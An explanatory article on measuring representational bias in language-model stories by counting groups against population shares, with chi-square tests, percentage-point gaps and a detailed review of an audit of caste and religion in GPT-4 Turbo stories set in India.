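# Measuring representational bias in generated text against population shares: group counts, chi-square tests and percentage-point gaps

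## What the method measures and where it came from

Representational bias is a systematic difference between how often a social group appears in the text a language model generates and how often it would appear under a stated outside standard, usually a census or a table of workforce statistics. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives; the text a user supplies is the prompt. To estimate this difference, researchers auditing a model send the same prompt many times, collect hundreds or thousands of short stories, invented people or patient histories, and record which groups the characters belong to. They then compare the totals with the real population.

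The name "representational bias" can mislead because it has another meaning in the field. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a synonym for intrinsic bias, meaning bias in a model's internal numerical representations before the model is applied to a task. Auditors who count characters need only the model's outputs, so they can study commercial systems whose internals are closed to outsiders.

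### One story and a thousand

A language model builds a text roughly one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word that could come next. The software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. After "The engineer put down", for example, the model might assign 70% to "his", 25% to "her" and 5% to "the". Most runs would then continue with a man and some with a woman. That draw affects later ones, because a matching name and pronouns tend to follow once "her" is in the text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the more probable words. Halving it from its neutral value of 1 would change the probabilities in this example to roughly 88%, 11% and less than 1%.

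The same prompt from the same user yields different stories. Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, complains that much early research and press coverage ignored this and reported a single response as "what AI says", which he likens to a carmaker calling an engine safe after one lap of the track. One story shows that the model can produce such a story, but almost nothing about how often it does. A model that makes 5% of its engineers women and a model that makes 60% of them women can both return a woman on the first try. A thousand stories would make the difference clear, with about 50 women from the first model and about 600 from the second.

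The outputs an auditor collects are a sample of all the outputs the model could produce. A group's share is the fraction of the sample that belongs to that group. Percentage points measure the difference between two shares. A rise from 50% to 80% is a rise of 30 percentage points, which is also a 60 percent increase relative to the initial 50%.

The remaining term is the p-value, which is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if only chance is at work. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. A fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 11%. Such a result is too common to show that the coin is loaded. If the coin lands heads 80 times in 100, the share is still 80% and the gap from fairness is still 30 points, but a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided only about once in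 a billion sets of 100 tosses. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the coin is fair, but the calculation assumes the coin is fair. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. In an audit, the population figures take the place of the fair coin, and each story is a toss.

### Which harm the counts can detect

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, distinguish representational harm from allocational harm. They define representational harm as denigrating or subordinating attitudes towards a social group, and include erasure, the omission or invisibility of a group's language and experiences. Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, as when a model that helps to screen résumés passes over qualified applicants from one group. An audit of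 stories includes no allocation decisions, so it cannot measure allocational harm, though Gallegos and colleagues note that how people see a group can affect how institutions treat it.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses Kate Crawford's scheme, which lists four forms of representational harm: stereotyping, denigration, failure to recognise that a group exists, and under-representation. The counting method is designed to measure under-representation, which concerns how often a group appears in a text, if at all, rather than stereotyping, which concerns what the text associates with the group when it does appear.

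A group can be over-represented in generated text and still be stereotyped. Gillespie asked for stories about a person who faces discrimination at work and then goes home to cook a favourite meal, and the main character was female in 195 of 200 responses. The stories repeated the idea that discrimination is a woman's problem, or that cooking is a woman's comfort. An auditor who counted only gender would have recorded a large surplus of women and missed these stereotypes. Whether a measured shortfall is harmful also depends on which standard of fair representation one accepts.

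### The procedure in five steps

An invented example shows the whole procedure. An auditor wants to know whether the fictional doctors a model writes about match the demographic makeup of doctors in a certain country.

1. Prompt repeatedly. The auditor asks 500 times for a short story about a doctor's working day, opening a fresh conversation each time so that earlier stories cannot influence later ones.
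2. Code the groups. Under a written rule, a reader or a program assigns each doctor to a group, for instance by the pronouns in the text. Suppose 300 are women and 200 are men.
3. Choose a benchmark, meaning the population shares for comparison. Official figures put women at 40% of the country's doctors, so a model that matched the workforce would write about 200 women in 500 stories.
4. Test the fit. A chi-square goodness-of-fit test compares all the observed counts with all the expected ones and yields a single p-value. For 300 women where the benchmark predicts 200, it is far below one in a million.
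5. Report the gaps. Women make up 60% of the fictional doctors and 40% of the real ones, a gap of +20 percentage points; for men the gap is −20.

The last step is necessary because a p-value does not measure the size of a mismatch. If the auditor had collected 50,000 stories and found 41% women, the p-value would have been about five in a million, even though the gap was only one percentage point, which no reader would notice. The order of the steps also matters, because an auditor who picks the benchmark after seeing the counts can usually find one that makes the model look better or worse.

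### From image search to generated stories

Most of these steps predate today's chatbots. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, applied them to Google's image search. They took occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the percentage of women in each, and in July 2013 downloaded the top 100 images for each of 96 job titles. Three paid online workers labelled the people in every image, and the researchers used the majority label. They dropped "firefighter" because the labellers agreed on only 64% of its images, many of them dark silhouettes in uniform, and "hairdresser" because the pictures also showed clients. After these and other exclusions, 45 occupations remained.

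Women were somewhat underrepresented in the image results. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, the researchers' statistical model predicted about 45% women in the images, and the data were compatible with about 39% to 48%. Kay and colleagues also tested whether the images exaggerated the imbalance in jobs dominated by one sex. Their evidence for this was weaker (a p-value of 0.06 in the most direct comparison). The distinction between these two patterns is still used. A model can underrepresent a group in every occupation, or it can exaggerate each occupation's stereotype, and an average over all occupations will hide the second pattern.

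They also tested whether the gender balance of the pictures affects viewers. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, saw a set of results with a manipulated gender balance, and estimated again. In the fitted model, replacing an all-male page with an all-female one would shift the second estimate by about seven percentage points. The effect is small, and the experiment measured it within minutes of exposure, but few studies of representation check for an effect on viewers.

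An early landmark for language models is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to male words like "man" and to female ones. The male words were more probable for 83% of 388 occupations. This figure is a share of occupations, not of characters in GPT-3's writing, since the test involved no generated text. It also counts a slight male lean the same as an overwhelming one. A second measure, the average logarithm of the female-to-male probability ratio, does reflect the strength of the lean. It was −1.11, which makes the female words typically about a third as probable as the male ones if the logarithms are natural, as is usual. With prompts such as "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14. *Using DeepSpeed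 and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports the same measure for a later model, with a milder −0.77.

Brown and colleagues also counted words in generated text, but to measure stereotyping, since their prompts already specified the gender. They generated 800 outputs for each of several prompts, such as "She was very", and found that words about appearance, like "beautiful" and "gorgeous", were used more often for women. They compared neither the probabilities nor the word counts with the actual workforce, so a reader could not tell whether GPT-3 exaggerated the real division of labour, copied it or understated it.

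Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, made that comparison for GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They generated 396,000 completions of sentences such as "The woman works as a", extracted the job titles, and matched 44 of the 50 most common to US labour statistics for 2019. The output included stereotypes, such as women as maids and receptionists and men as plumbers and truck drivers, but on the whole it divided jobs by sex less sharply than the US labour market did. In jobs where women hold less than a quarter of the posts, GPT-2's share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points higher than the real one, and in jobs where they hold more than three quarters, it was 6.5 points lower.

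Labour statistics were needed to show both that GPT-2 had the gender balance within most jobs about right and that it drew on far too few jobs, especially for women. The narrow range of jobs is harder to see by eye. The model's five most common jobs for women made up 41% of its completions about women, while the five most common jobs of real American women employ 17% of them. For men, the figures were 24% and 10%.

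Kirk and colleagues named the group in the prompt and counted the jobs in the generated sentences. Because they requested the same number of sentences for each group, they had to rescale the results to match the actual workforce before comparing them. Story audits avoid this step by letting the model fill in the group. A shortcut is to ask the model directly. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) gave models a sentence about a worker's duties, demanded a one-word answer, male or female, and compared the answers with official statistics and human perceptions. But a forced guess differs from a story. If 60% of the people in a job are men, "male" is the best guess every time, so a model that always makes the best guess will answer as if the job had no women.

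Gillespie's study introduced the use of open-ended stories. He wrote five prompts and, in spring 2023, ran each one 50 times on each of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing, refreshing the tool between attempts. Excluding refusals, he had 954 responses, which he and his assistants coded by hand. One prompt asked for a story about two people who meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. Of the 198 love stories, one was about a queer couple, 177 were clearly about a man and a woman, and 20 omitted a pronoun but also seemed to be about a man and a woman.

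He declined to treat the tallies as statistical measures because another two hundred prompts might give a different spread. That is true of every sample, and statistical tests are designed to account for it. If the stories were independent draws, one case in 198 is compatible with an underlying share from almost zero to a little under 3%, which is still very low. His other reservation is harder to answer. He asked whether love stories ought to match the proportion of LGBTQ people in the population at all, and if so, whether in the American population or the world's. He concluded that people would not agree on an answer. His study therefore shows that queer couples were nearly absent, but has no benchmark for measuring the shortfall.

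Seth and colleagues used the same design, with repeated story prompts and a fresh start for each baseline story. They added the missing comparison by checking caste and religion in stories about India against government population records. A group can be rare in a set of stories because few people belong to it or because the model underrepresents it. Researchers can't tell which from the counts alone, but they can by comparing the counts with population figures for the same people the stories describe.

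## A complete example: caste and religion in stories set in India

Seth and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 short stories about births, weddings and deaths in India. They wanted to know whether the mix of castes and religions in the stories matched India's population, and whether a mild request for variety would bring it closer.

### The four caste categories

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, found mainly in South Asia. Traditionally, it has four broad classes, with Brahmins, the priestly class, at the top. These classes contain more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, and people tend to marry within their own. Caste began in Hinduism but extends well beyond it. Pew Research Center's *Measuring caste in India* describes a survey of nearly 30,000 adults in 2019 and 2020, in which 98% of respondents identified with a caste, whatever their religion.

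Nobody can compare 3,000 groups using a few hundred stories. The researchers therefore used four administrative categories, which the Indian government created to reserve university places and public jobs for disadvantaged groups:

- Scheduled Castes (SC) are mostly Dalits, the people whom others once shunned as "untouchable".
- Scheduled Tribes (ST) are tribal communities, which stand outside the caste system proper.
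- Other Backward Classes (OBC) are castes in the middle of the hierarchy that the government also regards as disadvantaged.
- General Castes are everyone else, including the historically privileged castes.

In the Pew Research Center survey, 25% of Indians placed themselves in the Scheduled Castes, 9% in the Scheduled Tribes and 35% in the Other Backward Classes, leaving roughly 30% for the General Castes. These shares differ greatly between states, so the audit compared each state's stories with that state's own population. The researchers cite the 2011 census as their source, but it did not count Other Backward Classes.

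### How the researchers collected the stories

They chose birth, wedding and death rituals because these events are closely tied to both caste and religion in India, whereas a story about a day at the office might reveal neither. They set the stories in four states: Uttar Pradesh in the north, Tamil Nadu in the south, Odisha in the east and Rajasthan in the west. They left the model's settings at their defaults, including a temperature of 1.

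The researchers used two kinds of prompt. The first asked for a 500-word story about a ritual in a given state, and they used these stories to study religion. The second added the words "mentioning the caste of the main participants, if and where relevant", and they used those stories to study caste. Because the second prompt raised the subject, the caste figures don't measure how often GPT-4 Turbo would mention caste unasked.

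Each category came in three types. The baseline prompt made the request and nothing more, in a fresh conversation every time. The other two types added the line "Here are the stories you generated previously", followed by those stories, and then one of two endings:

- "Please give me another story."
- "Please give me a different story."

The researchers call the first ending an implicit request for diversity and the second an explicit one. Because both prompts include the earlier stories, each new story can depend on them, unlike in the baseline.

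Both endings deliberately avoid mentioning caste or religion. Seth and colleagues list their rejected prompts in an appendix, including one that asked for a story "with another religion as the backdrop". A model trained to follow instructions would have supplied another religion, which would have revealed little about its own tendencies. They also considered listing attributes that the model might vary, such as the name of the ritual, the religion and the caste. But earlier work had found that the order of such a list affects which item a model attends to most, and the team could not hand-code the stories from every order.

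Two categories, three rituals, four states and three prompt types make 72 combinations. Each combination has 100 stories, for a total of 7,200, half for religion and half for caste.

The researchers read all the stories themselves. They inferred religion from details such as rituals, gods, scriptures and places of worship, and looked up each caste name in central and state government lists. They counted a birth story set among the Dhobi, a community of washermen, as a Scheduled Caste story because Uttar Pradesh lists the Dhobi as a Scheduled Caste. Some stories gave no clear sign of a religion, and some named castes that do not exist. The researchers then compared each set of 100 stories with the state's population using a chi-square goodness-of-fit test, without correcting for the number of tests.

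### Castes in the baseline stories

General Castes were over-represented in the baseline stories for every ritual in every state, and all 12 differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). The table gives the General Caste share, in percent, from the charts in Seth and colleagues. Each cell lists the baseline first, then "another story", then "a different story".

| State | Population | Birth stories | Wedding stories | Death stories |
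| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajasthan | 27 | 70 / 16 / 27 | 78 / 23 / 24 | 78 / 7 / 12 |
| Odisha | 15 | 50 / 11 / 27 | 51 / 15 / 18 | 39 / 9 / 3 |
| Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52 / 12 / 27 | 54 / 29 / 30 | 28 / 12 / 16 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 / 73 / 65 | 84 / 39 / 42 | 77 / 23 / 23 |

Among the birth stories, the researchers report the largest excess for Uttar Pradesh, at 54 percentage points, and the smallest for Odisha, at 34. (The rounded shares in their chart give 56 and 35.) Among the death stories, the excess ranges from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. The widest gap is 64 points, in the Uttar Pradesh wedding stories, where General Castes make up 84% of the stories but 20% of the population. The four population shares for Uttar Pradesh add up to only 91%, but if the missing nine points all belonged to General Castes, the gap would still be 55 points.

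The excess mostly displaced the Other Backward Classes and the Scheduled Castes. Other Backward Classes are half the population of Uttar Pradesh but accounted for 19% of its baseline birth stories, 12% of its death stories and 10% of its wedding stories. Scheduled Castes are 18% of Rajasthan's population but accounted for none of its baseline wedding stories. In Odisha's death stories, however, Scheduled Castes were overrepresented, at 23% against 17% of the population. The results for Scheduled Tribes are harder to interpret in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh, where the tribes make up 1% of the population and a representative model would produce roughly one such story in 100.

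The researchers also compared the stories' vocabulary by measuring how much more common each word was under one prompt than under another, with an adjustment to keep very rare words from dominating the list. The caste names that distinguished the baseline death stories all belonged to General Castes: Brahmin for Uttar Pradesh, Rajput for Rajasthan, Chettiar and Vellalar for Tamil Nadu, and Khandayat for Odisha. Words such as "respected" and "revered" were also more common in these stories than in those from the other two prompts. A second method linked words that appeared close together and identified the most densely connected ones, which for the baseline weddings included "opulent" and "regal". The baseline stories therefore had more high-status characters than the population would suggest, and their wording also emphasized status.

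Like caste, other details of the stories varied little. Every wedding in the audit was between a man and a woman. In the death stories, the phrase "the eldest son" was prominent because he usually performed the rites, and female relatives were largely missing.

### "Another story" and "a different story"

Both requests for variety changed the caste mix a great deal, but the size of the change varied widely. In Uttar Pradesh, asking for "another story" lowered the General Caste share of death stories from 77% to 23%, close to the population's 20%. The same request lowered the share in the state's birth stories only from 76% to 73%.

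In Rajasthan and Odisha the requests often overcorrected. General Castes are 27% of Rajasthan's population, but their share of its birth stories fell from 70% at baseline to 16% with "another story". The share for Other Backward Classes rose from 14% to 52%, compared with 42% of the population. "A different story" happened to match Rajasthan's population almost exactly, with General Castes at 27%, Other Backward Classes at 40%, and Scheduled Castes at 18%, which is also their population share. In Odisha's birth stories, "another story" came closer for General Castes, putting them four points below their population share, while "a different story" put them 12 points above it.

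Odisha's death stories changed the most. Scheduled Tribes are 22% of the state's population, and they accounted for 16% of the baseline stories, 32% of those for "another story" and 70% of those for "a different story". They went from six percentage points below their population share to 48 points above it. In the "a different story" set, General Castes fell to 3% and Other Backward Classes, who are 46% of the population, fell to 16%.

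Seth and colleagues conclude that neither request consistently reduces bias. That is right for the four groups taken together, as Odisha's death stories show, but both requests brought the General Caste share closer to the population figure in all 12 combinations of state and ritual. The average absolute gap for General Castes fell from a baseline of 45 percentage points to 13 with "another story" and 14 with "a different story", so the supposedly stronger wording was no more effective than the weaker one. A user who wanted a representative set of characters still could not have predicted, for a given state and ritual, whether either phrase would correct the share too little or too much.

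### Religion

The religion results were more lopsided, and the requests for variety hardly changed them outside Odisha. In Tamil Nadu, where 87% of people are Hindu, at least 99% of the stories were Hindu for every ritual and every prompt. In Rajasthan, where 88% of people are Hindu, the lowest Hindu share of the stories was 91%.

Uttar Pradesh is the most telling case because 19% of its people are Muslim, yet Muslim stories never exceeded 5% there. No prompt produced a Muslim wedding story. "Another story" raised the Muslim share of birth stories from 1% to 5%, but "a different story" produced no Muslim stories for any of the three rituals. The model evidently had many ways to vary a story without changing the religion. Muslims came close to their population share only in Rajasthan's death stories, where they make up 9% of the population and 8% of the stories produced by "another story"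 were Muslim.

Odisha's results again differed. The state is 94% Hindu, and the Hindu share of its death stories was 83% at baseline, 46% for "another story" and 3% for "a different story". The researchers write that the baseline over-represented Hindus in every state and for every ritual, but their chart contradicts this for Odisha's death stories. Muslims were absent from all of Odisha's religion results, so the non-Hindu stories fell under "other", a category that combines Christianity, Sikhism, Buddhism, Jainism and tribal religions. Many of these stories explicitly described their rituals as tribal. The researchers suspect that this reflects Odisha's tribal population, which at 22% is the largest of the four states, but they did not test the idea.

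More stories about tribal people, a neglected group, did not mean better-informed ones, and a reader who saw only the counts would miss this. On a close reading, the researchers found that these stories used the generic word "tribal" without naming a tribe and presented death as a celebration with music and dance. Odisha also had the highest rate of invented caste names, at 18.2%.

### Marriages between castes

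The model wrote far too many marriages between castes. The researchers had expected too few, since many Indian families still disapprove of such marriages.

They counted a marriage as inter-caste only if the partners came from two different groups among General Castes, Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes. A marriage between people from two different General Castes, which most Indians would call inter-caste, did not count. They left out couples with a partner from a Scheduled Tribe because the available marriage statistics do not cover such couples. The rates, in percent, were as follows:

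| State | Real marriages | Baseline | "Another story" | "A different story" | Independent draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajasthan | 2 | 16 | 53 | 59 | 63 |
| Odisha | 14 | 45 | 59 | 54 | 57 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3 | 39 | 58 | 48 | 44 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 9 | 18 | 68 | 65 | 59 |

The figures for real marriages are rough. According to The Hindu's *Just 5% of Indian marriages are inter-caste*, a team produced them by comparing the castes that husbands and wives gave separately in a 2005–06 national health survey. K.C. Das, a team member, told the newspaper that the team could not say whether this indirect method was accurate. But no plausible error in the survey could explain the gap between 2% and 53%.

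The last column of the table suggests an explanation. Suppose a writer picks the bride's group at random according to the population shares, and then picks the groom's group in the same way without looking at the bride's. If a group's share is p, the bride belongs to it with probability p, and the groom belongs to some other group with probability 1 − p. The chance of a mixed couple with a bride from that group is therefore p(1 − p), and adding this up over all the groups gives the total share of mixed couples. With three groups at 30%, 50% and 20%, the calculation is

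0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.62.

So 62% of couples would be mixed. Real couples are mixed much less often because the partners' castes are closely linked. A model that had learned this link would write few mixed couples, even if its overall caste shares matched the population's. A model that had learned only how common each caste is, and assigned one to each partner separately, would produce a rate near the formula's. The stories from the two diversity prompts fit this second pattern. Their rates are within 14 percentage points of the formula's in every state, and usually within ten, but exceed the real rates by 40 points or more. Seth and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was swapping identity labels in and out of a template instead of writing stories informed by the culture.

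The baseline largely fits this account too, although the model wrote 16% mixed couples for Rajasthan and the formula predicts 63%. That low rate mostly reflects how few characters were from outside the General Castes. The formula in the table uses the population's caste shares, whereas the baseline weddings in Rajasthan were 78% General Castes, 9% Other Backward Classes and no Scheduled Castes. If these shares describe the individual partners, then General Castes make up about 90% of the three groups and Other Backward Classes about 10%. Independent draws would then give 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, or 18% mixed couples, close to the 16% observed. The same calculation gives 25% for Uttar Pradesh (18% observed), 53% for Odisha (45%) and 51% for Tamil Nadu (39%). The baseline couples were thus a little more alike than chance would make them, but much less alike than real couples.

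Agreement with the formula is still only indirect evidence, since a different process could give the same total. The model might have written some stories about love across caste lines and given both partners the same caste in the rest. There is some sign of this in the weddings written for the diversity prompts. Words such as "acceptance", "barriers" and "inter-caste" were typical of them, so at least some of their plots were about the difference in caste.

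A model that overrepresents mixed couples in its stories may still favour same-caste couples when it gives advice. In *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), models from five families, including GPT, rated real matrimonial profiles and gave same-caste matches the highest scores.

### The authors' conclusions and stated limits

Seth and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo severely under-represented minority religions and disadvantaged castes. They also conclude that the bias was more deeply embedded than earlier work had suggested, because requests for variety shifted it only partly and unpredictably. The model seemed to exaggerate the advantage a group already had in its training text, a pattern they call "winner-takes-all", so more diverse training data might not be enough to fix the problem. They acknowledge that a user can always ask for a Muslim wedding and get one, but they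 want such stories to appear without the user having to ask.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They tested one model and expected others to behave similarly because most models learn from similar collections of text, but they did not check this. All the prompts were in English. Stories requested in Hindi, Tamil or Odia might differ, and real users may phrase their requests differently. Some of the coding may be wrong, because even government records document minority castes and religions poorly, though the researchers think any such errors are too few to change the main findings. Five of the six researchers grew up in India, and all five identify as General Caste. The team notes that its lack of first-hand experience of disadvantaged castes may have influenced how it interpreted the results.

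They also warn that OpenAI often changes its models without announcing it, so the results describe GPT-4 Turbo as it was when they collected the stories. Outsiders probably can no longer repeat the audit on the same model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the date developers would lose access to it, and by November the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

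## Counting groups in generated text

The percentages calculated from the stories in the Indian audit depend on what counts as one item and how to tell which group an item belongs to. Both must be decided before any test.

### Choosing the unit

An auditor can count stories, main characters, all characters or single words. Words are the easiest for a computer to count but the hardest to interpret, because they measure how much of the text a group occupies rather than how many of its members appear. A heroine may account for thirty uses of "she" and a minor male character for a single "he". Counting every character gives each person equal weight but does not distinguish their roles, such as surgeon and patient. Counting only the main character avoids this problem if a written rule settles which of two leads is the main one.

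A goodness-of-fit test requires each unit, whatever it is, to fall into exactly one category, because it compares counts that add up to the sample size with population shares that add up to 100%. A wedding story can easily fall into two categories, because the partners may come from different groups. Suppose a model writes 100 wedding stories about a country with three groups, A, B and C. In 60 stories, the partners come from the same group (17 couples from A, 33 from B and 10 from C). In the other 40, they come from different groups (20 couples from A and B, 8 from A and C, and 12 from B and C).

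| Group | Population | Stories featuring the group | Share of the 200 partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 45% | 31% |
| B | 50% | 65% | 49% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

The charts in Seth and colleagues give the percentage of stories in which each caste category appeared. Taken literally, that definition counts a story about a mixed-caste couple twice, and in some of their wedding sets more than half the couples were mixed. Counting this way can make a model seem to over-represent every group at once, which is impossible, even when the castes of the individual partners almost match the population. An auditor can count partners instead, though the two people in a couple are not independent draws. Another option is to make "mixed" a separate category, which then needs its own population figure.

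### Where the label comes from

The quickest way to label the people in generated text is to have the model do it. The auditor requests each invented person as a form with required fields, such as name, age and ethnicity, and a program tallies the ethnicity field. Every person then has exactly one label, and nobody has to interpret the text. But the field measures which group the model picks when it has to pick one, and requesting it can change the rest of the text. A model that has just filled in "Korean" will tend to choose a matching name and family history, whereas without the field it might have written someone of no discernible ethnicity. A fixed list of options also hides any group not on it. The caste prompts in the Indian audit were a less strict version of this approach, requesting a caste only "if and where relevant".

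Inferring a character's group from the finished text doesn't alter the output. Seth and colleagues, for instance, took Vedic chants or *prasad*, the food that worshippers receive after prayers in a temple, as signs of a Hindu story, and a mosque as a sign of a Muslim one. This method works only when the text contains clues that an informed reader would recognize, and writers often don't mention a character's identity when it is the majority one. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, in *We Don't Talk About That*, found the same pattern in stories that language models generated in Swedish and English, where dominant identities were often the default. An auditor who counted only explicit statements of race would miss most of the White characters in such stories and overstate the shares of other groups.

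Inferring groups from names and pronouns also leaves the generated text unchanged, and it works on collections too large to read. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 500,000 stories. For gender, it used three word lists: one with "she", "wife" and "Mrs", one with "he", "husband" and "Mr", and one for non-binary characters with "they" and "Mx". Characters with no match, which are common in first-person stories, were labelled "Unspecified". Those with matches on more than one list were labelled "Unsure", which would include anyone who goes by both "she" and "they". The lists could not identify transgender characters who use "she" or "he". They did find some romantic couples of two women, whereas a search for the word "lesbian" found none in the whole collection.

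Tools that infer gender from a first name are cruder. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, notes that they return only male or female. An audit that uses such a tool will therefore find no non-binary characters, even if the generated text contains them.

### Unclear and invented cases

One birth story from Uttar Pradesh describes baby Aarav's Annaprasana, where his grandfather reads from the Vedas. Seth and colleagues coded it as Hindu. In another, Mohan and Malti hold a "Saathiya ceremony" for their son Ravi, with barley flour and prayers to unnamed gods. The researchers could not trace the ceremony to any religion, so they coded the story as uncertain. They coded about 8% of the religion stories this way and generally left them out of the analysis.

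Suppose a set of 100 stories contains 84 about Hindus, 5 about Muslims, 3 about other groups and 8 that are uncertain. Without the uncertain stories, the Muslim share is 5 out of 92, or 5.4%. If all eight were about Muslims, it would be 13%. Both figures are below the 19% Muslim share of Uttar Pradesh's population. But if a group with the same counts made up 10% of the population, the model could have under-represented or over-represented it, depending on how the eight stories were classified.

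Leaving out unclear cases is harmless only if they have the same mix of groups as the clear ones. That is doubtful here, because Mohan, Malti and Ravi are common Hindu names, and a story in which Hindu life is the default is less likely to label it. If most of the unclear stories were of this kind, excluding them made GPT-4 Turbo look slightly more balanced than it was.

The distortion can be far larger when a language model does the coding. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was on file, and asked it for each person's race. The sample was 25% Black by design, but Haiku's answers implied a Black share of 9.7%. Haiku refused, answered "Unknown" or gave an answer outside the categories for 75% of the Black voters, 68% of the White voters and only 18% of the Hispanic voters.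 Even if every label it gave had been right, Black voters would have made up about 14% of the labelled people in the four main groups, but their true share of those groups was 28%. Haiku's 89% accuracy on the names it labelled doesn't reflect this undercount, because it excludes the names left unlabelled.

Some labels are clear but name a group that does not exist. For example, one story about a death in Uttar Pradesh features the "Dashkumar" caste. When a caste name was missing from the government lists, Seth and colleagues searched the web for it, and if they still could not find it, they coded it as a hallucination, meaning the model had made it up. The hallucination rate was 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh, 2.8% in Rajasthan, 4.9% in Tamil Nadu and 18.2% in Odisha.

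An invented caste has a population share of zero, so it cannot be a category in the chi-square test, which divides by each expected count. Dropping stories about invented castes raises every other group's share. If 40 of 100 Odisha stories were about Other Backward Classes and 18 were about invented castes, dropping the 18 would raise the Other Backward Classes share from 40% to 49%. These classes make up 46% of the state's population, so a shortfall of six points would become a surplus of three. The simplest safeguard is to publish the number of unclear and invented cases beside the group counts, so that readers can calculate the shares with and without them.

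### Fractional counts from names

Shieh and colleagues collected their stories between August and November 2023 from five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Each model responded 1,000 times to each of 100 prompts. The prompts asked for stories of up to 100 words about Americans at school, at work or with people close to them. Half the prompts were neutral, such as one about a student who excels in history class. The other half put one character in a position to help, instruct or pay for another, so the researchers tallied the two roles separately. Names typical of minorities were much more common among the characters who needed help, a difference that a combined count would have hidden.

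The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, one of the five audited models, to extract the names and gender words, and checked its work against 4,600 stories they had labelled by hand. They report precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of items in the stories that the model finds. At first, recall for gender references was only 80.4%, partly because the model had trouble telling whether "they" meant one person or several. After further training on 150 hand-labelled examples, precision was 98.0% for gender references and 98.1% for names, and recall was 97.0% and 99.3%.

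These averages may not hold for rare groups. If non-binary characters are 0.5% of the total, 4,600 stories with one character each contain about 23 of them, and the extraction could miss all 23 with hardly any effect on overall recall. The percentages also measure only whether the model copied the right words out of the story, not whether a name indicates a race.

About 91% of the responses used first names alone, and the US census publishes only surnames, so the researchers used Florida's voter records, which list the first names and self-reported race of 27 million people. For each name, they calculated the proportion of its bearers in each racial group. The voter file does not separate out Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander people, so for those names they used the nationalities of people on Wikipedia. They then split each character among the groups in these proportions, rather than assigning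 the character to the most likely group. They put "Sarah" at 74.9% White, so each Sarah adds 0.749 to the White count and a total of 0.251 to the other groups. A group's estimated share is the sum of its fractions divided by the number of named characters.

Splitting each name across groups is necessary because assigning it to the most likely group misses people from minorities who share names with the majority. Coding every Sarah as White would count 100 Sarahs as 100 White women, though about 25 in 100 real Sarahs are not White. The result still depends on the accuracy of the name table. The 74.9% comes from the main text of Shieh and colleagues, but their supplement gives 83.1% for Sarah and 74.9% for Sara, so the main text seems to have used the figure for the wrong spelling. The difference matters because the models reused a few names so heavily. The 612,181 named characters had only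 2,928 different first names, and 82,457 were called Sarah. Switching between the two figures for Sarah alone would change the overall White share by about one percentage point.

Fractional counting also pulls estimates toward the average of the name table. Take a reference population that is half group A and half group B. In group A, 80% of people are called Alex and 20% Billie, and in group B it is the other way round. An Alex therefore counts as 0.8 of an A. Now suppose 95% of a model's characters belong to group A, and their names follow the same pattern. The share called Alex is

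0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77,

and the estimated share of group A is

0.77 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.20 = 0.66.

A true share of 95% is estimated as 66%. The fractions are right only for a population with the same mix of groups as the table. Here, using them counts 20% of the Alexes as Bs when almost none are.

The average in the Florida file is 63.9% White, against 59.3% in the census figures that Shieh and colleagues use for comparison. A model whose characters had the same names as Florida's voters, in the same proportions, would seem to over-represent White people by almost five points. The five models' White shares in the neutral stories ran from 71% to 84%, well above what this mismatch could explain. If anything, these shares were too low, because they were pulled toward 64%.

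Pipal and colleagues measured the same effect in real people. Using probabilities from surnames alone, fractional counting estimated the Black share of their sample of voters at about 15%, when the true share was 25%. Assigning each voter the most likely race gave only 5.5%, because 82% of the Black voters had surnames for which that race was White. Adding the racial makeup of each voter's neighborhood brought the fractional estimate to within three percentage points of the true share, but this usually can't be done for fictional characters because they rarely have an address.

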